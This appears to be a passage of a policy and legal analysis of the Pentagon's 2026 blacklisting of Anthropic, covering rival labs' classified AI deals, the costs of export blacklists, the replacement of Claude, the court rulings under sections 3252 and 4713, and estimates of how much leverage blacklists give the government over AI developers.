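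Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) gives the date for xAI, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) gives the date for Google. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names all eight companies but gives no contract values or limits on use.

OpenAI published much more detail in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under the agreement, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, which adds little to existing rules. The practical limits are stronger, because OpenAI keeps its own safety filters, has its own engineers involved, and runs the models only in the cloud, so the military cannot install them on a drone. Wording added by 2 March also rules out deliberately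 tracking Americans, including with purchased commercial data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

OpenAI claims that this gives its agreement more safeguards than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, but one safeguard already looks uncertain. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing. But in the published text, only the requirement to test such weapons cites a dated version of the directive. The sentence on human control refers to law and policy in general, so OpenAI and the Pentagon could disagree about whether a looser policy would loosen that limit.

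The Pentagon has also pressed for weaker filters, seeking a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, according to records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

### Did the exclusion make them sign?

In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). Any developer that wanted new Pentagon business would therefore have faced the clause by early July, even if the government had not blacklisted Anthropic.

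Some rivals were also willing before the exclusion. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published on 15 February, reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their ordinary-user safeguards for unclassified Pentagon work. An official claimed that one of the three had also accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. He had an interest in making Anthropic look isolated, but xAI's agreement became public eight days later. xAI would almost certainly have signed without the exclusion. It was also the only frontier AI developer bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

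OpenAI is a less clear case. In mid-February it said that classified work would require a new or modified agreement. The administration was confident that OpenAI and Google would accept, but people familiar with the talks were doubtful. On the evening of 26 February, Altman told his staff that the company was seeking a classified deal that excluded domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without human approval, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI reached a deal the next day. It was already negotiating before the exclusion, but the exclusion probably sped up the signing because the Pentagon was about to lose the model it relied on most for classified work.

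Fear does not seem to explain OpenAI's decision. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* describes the ban as a possible warning to Google and OpenAI, but Altman criticised the Pentagon's threats on television the same day. OpenAI then told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

The exclusion may even have improved OpenAI's terms. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports, citing a source, that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a last deal when Hegseth announced the designation. According to the article, that deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. Three days later, OpenAI had a written promise that the Pentagon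 would not deliberately track Americans with such data. The word "deliberately" leaves the Pentagon some room, and the account of the offer to Anthropic rests on one unnamed source. But a buyer that has just banned one of its few suppliers has to offer the others better terms, much as Auriol and Søreide's work on debarment would predict.

The May agreements are even weaker evidence. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly sell chips, software or computing power, so a clause about how the military uses AI models is a much smaller concession for them than it would have been for Anthropic. Google signed two months after the exclusion, when a court had already suspended most of the government's measures. Most likely, the Pentagon's buying power alone would have got most of these companies to accept "any lawful use" by summer, and the exclusion made some of them sign sooner.

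A deterrent effect would show up in developers that wanted to refuse a demand but kept quiet. The government has since given them more reason to keep quiet. The June memorandum also told the Pentagon and other agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. CCIA notes that in September the D.C. Circuit majority read "deny", one of the harms in section 4713, to mean simply "to decline to grant or allow".

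OpenAI could fit that definition at least as well as Anthropic. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model on Pentagon systems, whereas OpenAI runs its models itself and can update the filters that block requests. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, accepted the lawful-use clause. Still, OpenAI's position now depends partly on officials' goodwill.

### What export blacklists cost the sender's own firms

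The losses of American suppliers are the best-measured cost to a government that blacklists. Crosignani and colleagues ran an event study of 250 cases from 2010 to 2022 in which a Chinese customer of an American company was added to one of the three lists. Over the following 20 days, the shares of the 156 affected suppliers fell an average of 2.5% more than market models predicted. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all 156 together about $130 billion.

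The suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their staff by 6.6%, compared with similar exporters to China in the same industry. Operating profit dropped by about a quarter of its average level, though investment held steady. Confidential Federal Reserve loan data covering 71 affected companies show that banks gave them fewer term loans, charged higher interest margins and lent for shorter periods. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace lost Chinese customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

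The $130 billion total is less certain than the 2.5% fall. Crosignani and colleagues multiplied the average loss of $857 million by the number of suppliers. If that loss is 2.5% of the average supplier's value, the average supplier is worth about $34 billion. A few very large companies must account for much of that average, so the total is too high if their shares fell by less than 2.5%. For the revenue and jobs figures, the researchers dropped 17 suppliers whose shares had reacted more to a later listing of the same customer than to the first. This biases the results towards finding harm, although the researchers report similar but noisier results with those suppliers included.

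Washington kept adding Chinese firms to its lists throughout the period despite these losses. Private losses weaken a threat only if the companies can make officials care about them. Investors in 156 firms spread over a dozen years are badly placed to do that. The suppliers of a large American AI developer would be better placed, since they are few and very large. If a blacklist forced Anthropic to cancel even a tenth of its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, a handful of chip and cloud companies would lose about $80 billion in future orders and would surely complain to the White House.

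China can also answer an American blacklist with one of its own. In May 2023, after a security review, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory-chip maker. Before most of the losses occurred, Micron estimated that about half of its sales to customers based in China were at risk, equal to a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue.

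*US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, described China's early retaliation as limited. Chinese officials were welcoming a new Micron plant in Xi'an despite the "purported sales ban", and Beijing was approving export licences for the chipmaking minerals it had begun to control in 2023. But Micron's sales of server chips to Chinese data centres never recovered, and in October 2025 Reuters reported that the company planned to leave that business.

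Beijing could retaliate much more strongly with rare earths. These metals go into the magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other products, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven of them. That September the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls, and by November both governments had agreed to suspend their new measures for a year.

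Washington therefore shelved a major expansion of its main blacklist within weeks. The truce also covered tariffs and farm purchases, so it is impossible to say how much the rare-earth controls achieved by themselves. Even so, American officials who want to blacklist another big Chinese AI developer now have to consider what car makers and arms manufacturers might lose if China retaliates.

### What it cost the Pentagon to replace Claude

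In mid-February, before the exclusion, a Pentagon official told Axios that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications. That difficulty helps explain the six-month phase-out. The United States went to war with Iran the day after Hegseth's post, so the armed forces were soon fighting while still relying on a supplier their own department called a security risk.

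| Date (2026) | Progress in replacing Claude |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Pentagon still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models for classified systems |
| 15 June | At least two thirds of AI workflows moved |
| 31 August | Grok and ChatGPT join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| 10 September | About 90% of classified work moved |
| Early October | Pentagon reports that it has stopped using Claude |

*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports the June testing, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports the August additions. The 90% figure is an estimate Michael gave reporters, published in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). It covers classified systems, while the June figure covers AI workflows in general, so the two do not form a single series. According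 to Michael, the Pentagon missed its 1 September deadline by about a month, though Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier.

Officials insist that the military lost nothing. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Neither gave a figure for the cost of the switch, and both had reason to call it painless, since Michael led the talks that ended in the exclusion and Sankar's company sells the system that had to change models.

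In contrast, an anonymous official told Vincent that tasks that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes using Claude at home. But the official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether Claude's replacements are worse.

The switch probably made the Pentagon's next threat more credible. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it, and Maven users can now choose among models from several companies. OpenAI and Google are therefore easier to replace now than Anthropic was in February. In the earlier invented example, blacklisting lost the Pentagon $100 million because replacing the model cost $500 million. If having rival models already installed cut that cost to $100 million, the same blacklisting would gain it $300 million.

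The cost and duration of the break are harder to trace for civilian agencies. At least five government agencies, including the Pentagon, were using or testing Claude when Trump issued his order, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The California injunction of 26 March allowed agencies to return to Claude but did not require them to. NASA reportedly used Mythos in April, but that is weak evidence of what the Treasury or the State Department did.

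The government has also contradicted itself in public. On 2 September Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and that the company had done what his side asked. The next day Michael posted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Private customers who hear both men have less reason to treat the exclusion as a judgment of the product, which limits the loss a Pentagon blacklist can cause elsewhere. For Anthropic, the contrast also shows that a deal with one department does not settle a dispute with another.

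### Gains for Anthropic and for suppliers abroad

The best evidence that the exclusion won Anthropic new users is Claude's rise to the top of Apple's free-app chart. To replace the Pentagon agreement's $100 million a year, Anthropic would need about 420,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year. An app at the top of the chart could gain that many, but the chart measures only downloads, so it cannot show whether Claude did.

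Before the exclusion took effect, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown since its refusal. Both had already been growing quickly, mostly through sales to businesses, so this is not evidence that the company gained by refusing. The press reported in April that British officials were trying to persuade Anthropic to expand in London. The invitation gives the company somewhere to go if relations with Washington worsen, but it does not replace American customers.

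OpenAI faced public criticism for stepping in. It rewrote the surveillance terms of its agreement within three days of signing it, which suggests that the criticism worried the company. If customers and staff punish a developer for taking a blacklisted rival's place, the Pentagon will find it harder to recruit the next replacement.

Foreign buyers could also turn to suppliers that Washington cannot reach. After the June export order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually move to domestic models, though he said Europe had no real alternative. He gave no figures. He also expected Anthropic and the administration to settle within 48 hours, but the order lasted another two weeks.

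This shift has occurred in other industries. Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose at companies outside the United States that already supplied the blacklisted firms, especially those in allied countries. ASML, for example, sold chipmaking machines to China for years before the Dutch government restricted those exports under American pressure.

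Foreign buyers of AI models have limited choice. A German bank worried about another order like June's would gain little by moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, because the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same letter. To avoid that risk, it would have to choose a weaker European model or a Chinese one, which might bring political trouble. If better alternatives appear, every American developer would lose foreign customers because of the order, including those that have done everything Washington asked.

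## What courts can undo, and how quickly

A blacklisted American developer can sue the government that listed it. In the inequality, a lawsuit mainly affects T, the number of months a blacklist lasts. The invented firm in the first example resisted the threat of a blacklist when it expected the listing to last one month, but gave in to the same threat when it expected 24. Anthropic filed two lawsuits over the same dispute on 9 March 2026. A California judge suspended the broadest measures after 17 days, while a court in Washington had not lifted any by late November.

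### Two lawsuits over one dispute

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had excluded it under two statutes. It could challenge the section 3252 exclusion and Trump's and Hegseth's posts in an ordinary federal trial court, and it chose one in California. It had to challenge the section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, where a firm must file its petition within 60 days of the notice, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

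| Stage (2026) | California: the two posts and the section 3252 exclusion | Washington: the section 4713 exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: judge grants an injunction | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the exclusion |
| Full ruling | 27 August: government broke the law | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Appeal | Government appealed the injunction on 2 April; both sides agreed to wait for the Washington ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

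Judges deciding requests for emergency relief generally consider how likely the firm is to win, whether it will suffer harm that no later remedy can repair, which side has more to lose in the meantime, and the public interest. Judge Rita Lin in California found for Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit also accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But the D.C. Circuit judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and thought it would be worse for judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The United States had been fighting Iran for over five weeks by then, and Anthropic might have had a better chance in peacetime.

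The early injunction was probably worth far more to Anthropic than the final judgment. The company had forecast that the government's measures, read broadly, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions". If that meant $3 billion, spread evenly over the last ten months of the year, Anthropic would lose $300 million a month. The injunction came 27 days after the posts, which would limit the loss to about $270 million. Waiting for the final ruling would have cost $1.8 billion. These estimates rely on an untested forecast by a party to the case. Customers also take time to leave, so the first month's loss was surely smaller, and an early injunction is more valuable because it can arrive before most of them have decided.

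The government appealed Lin's injunction but did not ask the appeals court to suspend it during the appeal, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. This helped keep the injunction in force for the five months until the final ruling.

### Why the two statutes gave opposite answers

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a military system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read these words as aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at open disagreement over contract terms. She cited the Pentagon's 2012 instructions, which described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms.

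Section 4713 lists similar dangers, but it applies to "any person" and ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the older law has "subvert". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, based the Washington ruling on the word "manipulate". According to CCIA, they defined it as to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which does not depend on motive. They also gave "deny" its plainest meaning, so a company that shapes its model and declines some uses of it fits the statute however good its reasons. The majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned but detailed account of the opinion.

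Judge Karen Henderson interpreted "manipulate" by looking at the words before it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Lawyers commonly assume that a general term at the end of a list means something of the same kind as the rest. She concluded that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, and cited the law's legislative history as support. On her reading, the term would not cover an "honest and upfront" contractor that enforces limits the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

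The statute's wording partly supports each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the other items don't all require malice. But if any deliberate control of a product counts as manipulation, Congress had little reason to list sabotage separately. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements describe a different threat.

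The two courts also disagreed about facts. Lin accepted Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new one. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each version, and that the Pentagon can't go on using models "trapped in amber". That is a fair point about a technology that improves every few months, but it applies equally to OpenAI and Google.

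Both statutes require the Secretary to consider milder steps. Lin found only boilerplate statements that none was available, and thought ordinary purchasing rules could have kept Claude out of military systems. The majority accepted that Hegseth preferred a "clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. A milder step may therefore not count as reasonably available if it takes more of the Pentagon's staff time.

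### Free speech and the missing hearing

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, so the two rulings are compatible on the statutes. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's memorandum, which tied the growing risk to Anthropic's hostile manner in the press. She also noted that the Pentagon had worked under the disputed limits for two years and praised the product.

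Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but he found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential. The courts differed partly because Lin had the two posts before her, with their insults, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal determination. But that determination rested on a memorandum that Lin had also considered, and the two courts drew different conclusions from it.

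The courts also disagreed over whether Hegseth had to give Anthropic a hearing before he acted. Lin held that the Pentagon had no urgent reason to skip it. The main fear in Michael's memorandum, that Anthropic could disable Claude in mid-operation, was a misunderstanding the company could have cleared up if the Pentagon had asked. The majority in Washington held that the need for speed justified a hearing afterwards. It added that any error was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's materials on 19 March and responded, and Hegseth still refused to reconsider on 3 June.

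That reasoning gives a government little incentive to hold the hearing first. The official who reconsidered the exclusion had announced in February, "This decision is final," so his refusal in June to reverse it is weak evidence of what an open-minded official would have decided in March.

Anthropic argues in its petition to the full D.C. Circuit that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and of the circuit itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because in three major disputes since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch. The court had not decided whether to do so when he wrote on 20 November. Three cases are a small sample, and courts of appeals grant very few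 rehearings.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, agreed with Lin that invoking national security must not end judicial review. But he argued that a company can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", according to AFPI. Like the Pentagon's point about commanders, this is a better reason to replace Anthropic than to stop others from buying Claude.

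### What the California win did not change

Lin's injunction did not require anyone to buy Claude. In the following weeks, the administration was reportedly letting government employees and contractors keep using it, according to *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, a National Review opinion piece. The Pentagon still continued its replacement programme and finished it by early October.

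The section 4713 label on Anthropic stayed in force throughout. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that a week after Lin's final ruling, the Pentagon told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions". Because Hegseth had signed two determinations on the same day under different laws, Anthropic had to win in two courts.

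Contractors also had reasons to stay cautious. Hegseth had not withdrawn his post when the August ruling came. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer would not agree to an order blocking the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, although the government admitted that no statute allowed the ban. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could enforce the post by "quietly declining" to give work to firms that ignored it. A contractor that lost a bid this way would find it very hard to prove why.

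T is therefore not one number. If m₁ is the monthly profit from sales that only the government can restore, and m₂ the monthly profit from customers it has frightened off or forbidden to buy, the loss is

m₁ × T₁ + m₂ × T₂ + F

A court can quickly shorten T₂, the time that losses from other customers and partners last, but it has much less power over T₁, the time that losses from the government's own business last. In the invented example of a firm losing $100 million a month for 24 months, suppose that $10 million a month came from the government and $90 million from everyone else. If an injunction ends the second loss after one month but the first continues for all 24, the total is $330 million, more than three times the $100 million implied by a single T of one month. The two estimates are close for a developer with few government sales, and a quick win against the broad measures removes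 most of the pressure on it. A firm that depends on military contracts may recover almost nothing by winning in court.

### Challenges to the Section 1260H list

Chinese companies have fought the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies for much longer than Anthropic has fought its exclusion. The Pentagon listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, in January 2024 with no warning and no chance to respond (Todd, 2026, *Litigators of the Week*). Hesai sued that May and lost in July 2025. On 18 August 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026) reversed that decision, 27 months after Hesai sued.

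The appeals court held that the Constitution entitled Hesai to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the Pentagon finalised the listing. Damage to a firm's reputation does not trigger that right unless the government has also taken away something to which the firm has a legal claim. Hesai met this requirement because it had become ineligible for certain government contracts and forms of financial assistance. Lin relied on the decision nine days later because Anthropic had also lost its right to compete for federal work.

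Hesai won a hearing at the Pentagon, but the Pentagon can still list the company afterwards if it gives adequate reasons. By then, Hesai's customers had been reading for two and a half years that it was a Chinese military company. A hearing can correct a factual mistake, but it does little for a firm that officials have already decided against.

The drone maker DJI did worse on the same point. The Pentagon first listed it in 2022, and DJI sued in October 2024. The trial judge upheld the listing (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). On appeal, DJI had to show that the listing was damaging enough to shut it out of its business. The judges found that it was not, because DJI was still a market leader, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. But they gave DJI a partial win and sent the case back (Garcia, 2026), because the trial judge had upheld the listing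 for reasons other than the Pentagon's own. Courts can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency gave.

DJI's loss on that claim shows a risk for fast-growing AI developers, because strong sales despite a blacklist weaken a company's argument that the blacklist is ruining it. The government used this reasoning against Anthropic, citing news reports of its revenue growth in April and June. Lin gave the reports little weight because she had already suspended the government's measures by then. Anthropic would find the same growth figures harder to explain away in Washington, where no court had suspended the exclusion.

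AMEC, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, got off the list about four months after it sued, compared with 27 months for Hesai's partial victory. The Pentagon listed AMEC in January 2024, AMEC sued in August, and the Pentagon removed it in December, before any judge had ruled. A lawsuit can work this way when the case against a firm is weak, since officials may prefer to drop the firm quietly rather than defend the listing in open court.

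Xiaomi won an injunction against an older version of the Section 1260H list in 57 days. A deadline seems to be the main reason the case moved so quickly. Americans were about to lose the right to buy Xiaomi's shares, so the judge had a measurable harm to prevent by a known date. The Section 1260H list carried no comparable penalty in its first years, and a gradual loss of reputation gives a court no obvious date by which to act. The ban on Pentagon contracts that began in June 2026 gives newly listed firms a stronger case for urgency, which Alibaba's lawsuit may test.

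### Why export decisions are harder to challenge

Most lawsuits against federal agencies use the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's powers. In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted the Commerce Department's export functions from the act's judicial review provisions, so companies can't use it to challenge export controls. Anthropic's best argument against the June order on its models was that giving a foreign user access to a model through the cloud is not an export. A firm would normally bring that claim under the 1946 act.

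An American developer could still bring two kinds of claim. It could argue that an order unconstitutionally punished its speech or denied it a hearing, because courts don't assume that Congress meant to bar constitutional claims unless it says so very clearly. It could also argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers, but judges usually require proof that the department violated a clear and specific command, and an ordinary misreading of the law is not enough.

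Such claims seldom succeed. FedEx sued in 2019, arguing that the department could not fairly hold it liable for banned items hidden among the millions of parcels it carries. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit agreed that it could hear such a claim but rejected it. The same month, the court ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company the department had put on the Entity List in July 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company had argued that the law did not permit listings for human rights abuses. By then it had spent two years on the list without relief from a court.

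A foreign developer like Zhipu has even fewer options, because foreign companies without property or a substantial presence in the United States generally can't claim a constitutional right to a hearing. It can ask a committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments to remove it from the Entity List. The committee can add a firm by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so any one department can keep a firm on the list.

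A lawsuit would probably have saved Anthropic some money in June, though not a decisive amount. Judge Lin took 17 days to rule on its first request in March, and the export order lasted only 18. But the law firm Perkins Coie won a temporary block six days after Trump's order against it. At that speed, Anthropic would have been back online 12 days sooner, saving about $150 million by the middle estimate of its losses. The department could then have issued a narrower letter the next morning. Suing would also have soured negotiations over a demand that Anthropic found easy to accept.

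### Deference and damages

Judges decide for themselves what a statute means and whether the Constitution protects someone. They defer much more to officials' predictions of danger, especially military ones, because they reason that officials know more and answer to voters. How much this helps a government depends on what the statute requires it to predict.

Under section 3252, the Pentagon needed some reason to expect covert sabotage. It had none, and Lin wrote that it would lose even with maximum deference. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, the Pentagon only had to believe that Anthropic controls how Claude behaves and might refuse some uses, which the company has never denied. The Washington judges also cited "more deference" on national security, but their reading of the statute had already settled most of the case. A government that can choose between the two statutes will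 prefer section 4713, which on this reading requires a weaker prediction.

Courts also defer more to officials acting as customers, who may weigh a supplier's public statements against their need for a working relationship. Lin held that the measures against Anthropic went beyond a customer's role because they were meant to stop private companies from dealing with it and to make an example of it to the industry. Anthropic would have had a far weaker case if the Pentagon had merely let its agreement lapse and bought from OpenAI.

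Officials can also make a decision harder to overturn by keeping their grievances out of it. In another 2026 case, the federal appeals court for California upheld an executive order with a plausible national security purpose, despite hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. Lin treated that case as different because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves. Their posts frightened contractors immediately but also gave Anthropic its best evidence. A more careful administration might issue a blacklist that does less immediate harm but lasts much longer.

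A firm that wins in court almost never recovers the money it lost. The federal government is immune from claims for damages unless Congress consents, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets judges cancel a decision but not award compensation. In the California case, the government suggested that Anthropic could sue for breach of contract. But federal contracts usually let an agency end them at its convenience and pay only for work already done and the cost of stopping, not the profit the firm expected. A contract claim would also cover only the Pentagon's own purchases, not business lost elsewhere.

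In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers personally for damages over retaliation against their speech. A developer that wins in court usually still has to pay its own legal bills, because the main law that makes the government pay them excludes companies worth more than $7 million.

The lack of damages can make it easier for blacklisted firms to get an early injunction, as it did for Xiaomi, because judges may treat losses the firms can't recover later as irreparable harm. But it also lets governments make unlawful threats at little risk to themselves. A government that loses in court pays its own lawyers and suffers some embarrassment, while the target bears the whole loss up to the ruling and whatever part of F continues afterward.

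The times in the table below run from the government's action to the first relief, because the firm's losses begin with the action rather than the lawsuit. For some instruments only one or two cases are available, so the times are examples more than averages.

| Instrument | Route to court | Time to first relief | What relief restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension or debarment | Objection to the agency, then a federal trial court | The firm normally has 30 days to object; court cases vary widely | The right to compete for contracts |
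| Presidential order against a named firm | Federal trial court | 6 days (Perkins Coie) | Its position under the main provisions, but not clients who had left |
| Section 3252 exclusion, with Trump's and Hegseth's posts | Federal trial court | 27 days (Anthropic) | The right to sell to agencies and contractors, with no duty on anyone to buy |
| Section 4713 exclusion | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days | None after more than eight months (Anthropic) | Nothing so far |
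| Product ban written into law | Federal trial court, on constitutional grounds | None (Kaspersky lost) | Nothing |
| Investment ban | Federal trial court | 57 days (Xiaomi) | Access to American investors and most of the fall in the share price |
| Section 1260H list | Federal trial court, then the D.C. Circuit | About 31 months (Hesai); about 11 months without a ruling (AMEC) | A hearing for Hesai; removal from the list for AMEC |
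| Entity List | Constitutional claims or a claim that the department wholly exceeded its powers | None after two years (Changji Esquel) | Nothing |
| Export order | The same narrow claims | No ruling; a deal ended the order after 18 days (Anthropic) | Sales of both models, on conditions that the government can enforce by reimposing the order |

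## How strong the leverage is over different AI developers

The orders of 2026 cost Anthropic little, partly because the worst of them ended within weeks. A blacklist that lasted a full year could cost far more, depending on how much of a developer's business it covers. One formula gives the size of the loss for any firm:

yearly loss = revenue × share exposed × fraction of that share lost

The share exposed is the share of the firm's sales that the order can affect. The fraction lost is the fraction of those sales that the firm neither keeps nor replaces. If a firm sells $10 billion a year, makes 5% of its sales to hospitals and loses half of those sales without replacing them, it loses $250 million.

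A reasonable annual revenue figure for a US developer of Anthropic's size is $68 billion, four times Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that the company's run-rate revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October. Using that estimate would raise every dollar figure below by 18% but would not change the percentages.

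### Six scopes, from one contract to the whole business

| What the order cuts off | Share exposed | Fraction lost | Yearly loss, low case | Yearly loss, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts only | 0.15–0.5% | 100% | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| All federal sales | 0.3–1.5% | 100% | $0.2 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Contractors' work on military systems | 0.5–2% | 100% | $0.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
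| All business with military contractors | 20–40% | 25–75% | $3.4 billion | $20 billion |
| Cloud hosts and chip suppliers | 47–100% | 50–90% | $16 billion | $61 billion |
| Foreign access to the top models (export order) | 13–60% | 50–75% | $4.4 billion | $31 billion |

Most of the shares are assumptions, because Anthropic publishes few of the figures needed. The low case combines the smaller share with the smaller fraction, and the high case combines the larger share with the larger fraction, so the true figure probably lies well inside each range. All six rows assume that the order stands for a year and that sales would otherwise have been flat.

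**Pentagon contracts.** The low case assumes a loss of $100 million a year, the most the July 2025 agreement could have paid. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the California court that he expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. This is a litigant's estimate, but Ramasamy also said that public sector run-rate revenue had quadrupled between December and January, so the high case doubles his figure. OpenAI's exposure is similar. TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, a market research note, put OpenAI's $200 million government award at 0.8% of its run-rate revenue in early 2026. By the third quarter, OpenAI's growth had reduced that share to about 0.5%.

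Any estimate of all federal sales has to assume what civilian agencies spend on Claude, because nobody seems to have published a figure. The low case assumes that they spend as much as the Pentagon, and the high case assumes twice as much.

**Contractors' military work.** Anthropic read the formal notice as requiring contractors to drop Claude only where they used it directly in Pentagon contracts, and government lawyers later accepted that reading for section 3252. Part of this business comes from software companies that build Claude into their own products. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that the design software maker Figma told investors in May that the dispute could harm its sales to the government if it found no suitable replacement for Claude. A company in that position has to build a version of its product on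 another model for federal customers. It may then find it cheaper to give all its customers that version, in which case Anthropic would also lose private sales that no order restricted.

In his February post, Hegseth claimed that the ban covered all of Anthropic's business with military contractors. Before the post, Fortune (2026) wrote that such a ban could "eviscerate" Anthropic's growth. The United States supplied nearly two thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. If 30–60% of those American sales go to companies with Pentagon contracts, 20–40% of Anthropic's total sales are exposed.

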